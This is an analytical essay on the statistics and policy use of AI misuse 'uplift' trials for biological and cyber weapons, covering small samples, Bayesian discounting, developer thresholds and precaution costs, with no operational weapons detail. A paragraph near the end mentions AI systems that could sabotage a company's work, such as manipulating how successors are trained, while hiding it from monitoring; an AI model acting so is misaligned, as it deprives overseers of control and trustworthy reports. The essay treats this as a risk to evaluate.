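Trials of attack planning share some weaknesses with the early classroom studies of ChatGPT. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, and those with only the internet scored 25%, a ratio of 2.53. According to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), the groups had only 8 to 10 people, so a few unusually able participants could have changed the ratio considerably. All the participants made critical errors, so the ratio is weak evidence of how much the model would raise the chance of a successful attack.

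For dangerous capabilities, publication incentives may instead make the published effects too small. Education researchers usually hope to find that a tool works, but a developer would often welcome a finding that its model gives no help with weapons, since a finding that it does help could delay a release or require costly safeguards. Suppose developers ran many trials with 40 people per group, the true effect was 0.6 standard deviations, and they published only the trials without a significant result. The published average would be about 0.31 standard deviations, or about half the true effect.

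There is no direct evidence that developers select results in this way, and Anthropic did publish its ratio of 2.53. Developers also have some incentive to publish alarming results, which attract attention and can make their products seem powerful. The clearer problem is that few developers have published anything. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with a human uplift trial. Paskov and colleagues repeatedly asked people in industry for interviews, but only one agreed. With so few published trials, a statistical adjustment for missing results would be little better than a guess.

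Developers' reassuring conclusions need checking too. In its February report, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as very low. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and found that the report did not adequately support the rating. METR criticized the quality of the analysis, which doesn't show that the risk was high.

### The average participant and the determined attacker

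A school can reasonably choose a tutor by its average effect because it has to teach all its pupils, but an attacker may be very different from the average study participant. Suppose that 100 novices each have a 10% chance of completing a harmful task without AI, and that a model raises the chance to 40% for five of them and does nothing for the other 95. The average success rate rises only from 10% to 11.5%, a risk ratio of 1.15, and a trial would need about 6,700 people per group to detect it reliably. But if would-be attackers resemble those five, the model makes them four times as likely to succeed.

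Company thresholds don't always specify which of these figures matters. OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological capability is whether a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the policy, objects that this could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them.

Attackers can also choose their method. Suppose there are five routes to the same harm, each with a 2% chance of success, and AI raises the chance on one of them to 6%. A study that weights all five equally would find an average of 2.8% with AI, 1.4 times the chance without it, but an attacker who recognises the best route would triple their chance.

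A study of single attempts can overstate the ratio by which AI raises a persistent attacker's chance of success, while greatly understating the additional danger. For example, if AI raises the chance of success per attempt from 5% to 7.5%, the ratio is 1.5. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success rises from 40% to 54%. The ratio falls to 1.35, but the absolute gain grows from 2.5 percentage points to 14.

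It isn't clear, however, that able or determined people gain more from AI, since they may need it less. In the laboratory biology trial, Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that the benefit depended on participants' reasoning scores or previous experience. They could check this only for cell culture, and the trial was too small to rule out important differences. The average benefit may not reflect how much an attacker would gain, but nobody has shown how large the error is or in which direction it runs.

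### Steps that AI may not help with

An attacker also has to obtain materials, do physical work, avoid detection and perhaps persuade others to join. These steps resemble the reviews and approvals that limit how much a firm's output rises when coding gets faster. But speeding up a job is different from raising its chance of success.

Suppose an attack has three stages, and the chance of success is 20% for planning, 10% for production and 10% for delivery. The overall chance is 0.2%. If AI doubles the chance of successful planning and changes nothing else, the overall chance also doubles, to 0.4%. The later stages keep the overall chance low, but they don't reduce the relative increase from AI.

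The ratio does shrink if the people whom AI helps through planning are worse at the later stages. If they have only a 5% chance at each one, the overall chance rises from 0.2% to 0.25%, a ratio of 1.25. If production is impossible for everyone, better planning adds nothing. To judge whether physical and organisational barriers justify a discount, researchers would need to know who gets past the first stage because of AI and how those people do at the later stages.

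Anthropic expects an amateur attacker to need help with dozens of questions over weeks or months. It concedes in the February report that it can't easily tell from strong test results how much a model would help with a real project of this kind. It doesn't know how skilled the attackers would be, experts disagree about how much practical know-how matters, and its tests use substitutes for the dangerous tasks. These problems make any estimate of the danger less certain, which can justify either raising or lowering it.

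### What a discount does to an estimate

Suppose a misuse study reports a risk ratio of 2.5, but an analyst who has seen many early results shrink expected about 1.2 before reading it. The analyst can use Bayesian statistics to combine this expectation with the study's result, giving more weight to whichever is more precise.

The calculation uses natural logarithms, which put a doubling and a halving at equal distances from no effect. The logarithm of 2.5 is 0.916, and the study's standard error on that scale is 0.45. The logarithm of 1.2 is 0.182, and the analyst gives the prior a standard deviation of 0.3. The combined estimate is

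(0.916/0.45² + 0.182/0.3²) / (1/0.45² + 1/0.3²) ≈ 0.41

The combined estimate has a standard deviation of 1/√(1/0.45² + 1/0.3²), or about 0.25, on the log scale. Converting back from logarithms gives a ratio of about 1.5, with a 95% interval from 0.92 to 2.45.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Chance that the ratio exceeds 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study taken at face value | 2.5 | 1.03 to 6.0 | 69% |
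| Prior alone | 1.2 | 0.67 to 2.16 | 4% |
| Study and prior combined | 1.5 | 0.92 to 2.45 | 13% |
| Combined, with a prior twice as wide | 1.9 | 0.95 to 3.9 | 45% |

The discount removes two-thirds of the apparent increase and lowers the upper limit from 6.0 to 2.45. The discounted evidence is still compatible with a ratio almost as high as the one the study originally reported.

A buyer of software can usually act on the central estimate. Suppose the same numbers described a sales tool, with the ratio comparing deals closed with and without it, and the licence paid for itself at a ratio of 1.25. The buyer would have a 77% chance of at least breaking even. Buying a poor tool would not be very costly, because the firm could cancel the licence after a year, and neither would passing up a good one.

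A safety decision may depend on the upper end of the range. Suppose safeguards are worth having only if the ratio exceeds 2, which has a 13% probability after the discount. They are then justified if the harm they would prevent in that case is more than about eight times their cost. If the study were taken at face value, the harm would need to be only about 1.5 times the cost. The discount therefore matters a great deal when the harm and the cost are similar in size, but it hardly matters when the harm could be a pandemic, because that would far exceed the cost of the safeguards.

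The prior largely determines the result. In this example it has 69% of the weight, and doubling its width more than triples the chance that the ratio exceeds 2. An analyst who took the prior from studies of schools and offices has already assumed that misuse resembles those settings, which is what the discounting argument was supposed to establish. The calculation also treats the study's error as random. An analyst who thinks the study is biased upwards should correct for that too, unless the prior already includes the correction.

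### How developers use uplift results

Anthropic's planning trial once had a threshold ratio of 2.8, which would have indicated the need for the company's stricter "ASL-3" safeguards. Claude Opus 4 fell short at 2.53, but Anthropic applied those safeguards anyway because, it said, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training. Claude Sonnet 4, with a ratio of 1.70, kept the weaker safeguards.

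The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 describes its thresholds for weapons in words. A model crosses the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. For novel ones, it must "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise, so that a well-funded team no longer needs to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The policy says Anthropic can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

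Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons now requires that a model be able to replace a leading specialist. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it previously required only significant help. A trial could therefore find a large and real uplift for an expert team without showing that the model meets the threshold. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 remained below the threshold, even though the model could, without safeguards, give significant help to well-resourced attackers. The company called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models.

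Uplift trials are now one kind of evidence among several. In February, Anthropic said it reserved them for models below the frontier, where it was unclear whether strict safeguards were needed. More capable models were getting those safeguards regardless. By September, when it published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic was using uplift trials alongside automated tests and expert reviews. It said it might skip the trials for models that do not advance the frontier. Anthropic concedes in the card that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model crosses the threshold for known weapons, and it "conservatively" treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed it.

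For novel weapons, the same card relies heavily on expert judgement. Reviewers rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. In a separate exercise, biologists and specialists in using language models worked together to plan the defence of a crop against an engineered disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of generalists, and seven of the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

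That exercise had no group working without AI, so it can't measure uplift directly. Participants' opinions are a poor substitute, as METR's programming trial showed. But the reviewers found that people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. This suggests that help that looks expert may be worth less to an amateur.

The November exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2 produced higher numbers but similar uncertainty. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's estimate that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days. The teams had 16 hours, which implies they worked more than seven times as fast. But no team's report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model did not cross the threshold, but complains that Anthropic hasn't said what number would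 have changed its decision. The complaint is justified, because without a number outsiders can't tell whether the company discounted a high result for good reasons or moved the threshold to accommodate it.

OpenAI similarly acts before it has firm proof of how much a model helps. Its policy compares the help a model gives novices with what they could do using the tools of 2021. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the High level until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. In August 2026, it treated its updated GPT-5.6 models as High in both biology and cybersecurity, and applied the matching safeguards.

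### Precaution and its costs

The case for precaution holds even if the headline ratio is too high. Anthropic argues that even a modest increase in the risk of a biological attack deserves high priority, because such attacks are hard to defend against and may come without warning. Its February report cites estimates of 7 to 13 million excess deaths from Covid-19. Suppose that each year there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that kills ten million people, which gives an expected toll of 10,000 deaths a year. If AI multiplied that chance by the headline ratio of 2.5, it would add 15,000 expected deaths a year. The discounted ratio of 1.5 would still add 5,000.

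These figures are illustrative. They are based on the assumptions that every attacker has the model and that its help carries through to the finished attack. But they show why proving that an early result was three times too high may not change the decision.

Waiting for better evidence is also risky, because a model can become more dangerous after its release. Righetti notes on METR's website that outsiders may take months to build tools that make a model more useful. A trial run before those tools exist could miss part of the danger. He thinks it is still unknown whether such trials overstate or understate real effects.

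Acting on inflated results has drawbacks too. Safeguards that block biology questions also block doctors, students and vaccine researchers. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while continuing to restrict areas such as virology and toxicology. Repeated warnings based on weak studies could also make governments less willing to act on a well-supported one. Spending on an exaggerated danger also leaves less money for others.

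A rule that always acts on the upper limit would be too cautious, because a small, careless study can have a very high upper limit. Better evidence, such as a good null result, has to be able to justify looser restrictions. In the Bayesian example, suppose a new study with nine times as many people had found a ratio of 1.2 instead of 2.5. With a standard error of 0.15, it would have brought the upper limit down to 1.56.

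Developers can usually choose an option between releasing a model without restrictions and withholding it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model offered in two forms. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while approved organisations can apply for the less restricted Mythos. Narrow restrictions like these are easier to justify on uncertain evidence because a company can loosen them later. A permanent ban on a whole field of questions would need much stronger evidence.

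### Systems that act without a user

Uplift is a less useful measure when an AI system does the work itself. If a person only has to start an agent and wait, their skill hardly matters, and testers learn more by giving the system the whole task and recording what it achieves.

In 2026, after reviewing test results and expert assessments of a new model, Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyberattack capabilities, the highest level in its policy. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the model's release for this reason. Evidence that novices gain little from chatbots would have been largely irrelevant, because the concern was what the system could do.

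Agents can also increase harm by increasing the number of attacks. Suppose a criminal working by hand attacks ten companies a month and succeeds against 10% of them, or one company. With agents, the criminal attacks 1,000 companies a month and succeeds against 5%, or 50. The risk ratio per attack is 0.5, which looks like negative uplift, but the number of victims is 50 times as high.

In its September 2026 threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) tried to assess uplift in speed, scale and depth in real cases of misuse. This captures more of what agents change than a success rate does. But investigators have to guess what the attackers would have achieved without AI, and they see only the attackers they catch. These may be the careless ones, so the cases are a poor guide to how much AI helps the most capable attackers.

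Comparing people with and without AI doesn't help if no person intends the harm. Anthropic's policy has a separate threshold for AI systems that could sabotage important work, for example by manipulating how a company trains their successors. Evaluators then need to know whether a system would do this, whether it could hide it, and whether monitoring would stop it, and a control group without AI can't tell them any of that. The policy's threshold for automated research isn't based on uplift either. It covers a doubling in the pace of progress and also models that could replace the company's researchers.

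Tests of the system alone can still overstate its capabilities, because a simulated network may be easier to attack than a well-defended real one. They can also understate them, because the system might perform better with better tools. Tests can also become too easy. In its August assessment of an unreleased model, Anthropic said that its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer registered increases in capability, according to Axios. The discounts for human studies can't correct these problems, because they concern how people use AI and how researchers measure the difference it makes.
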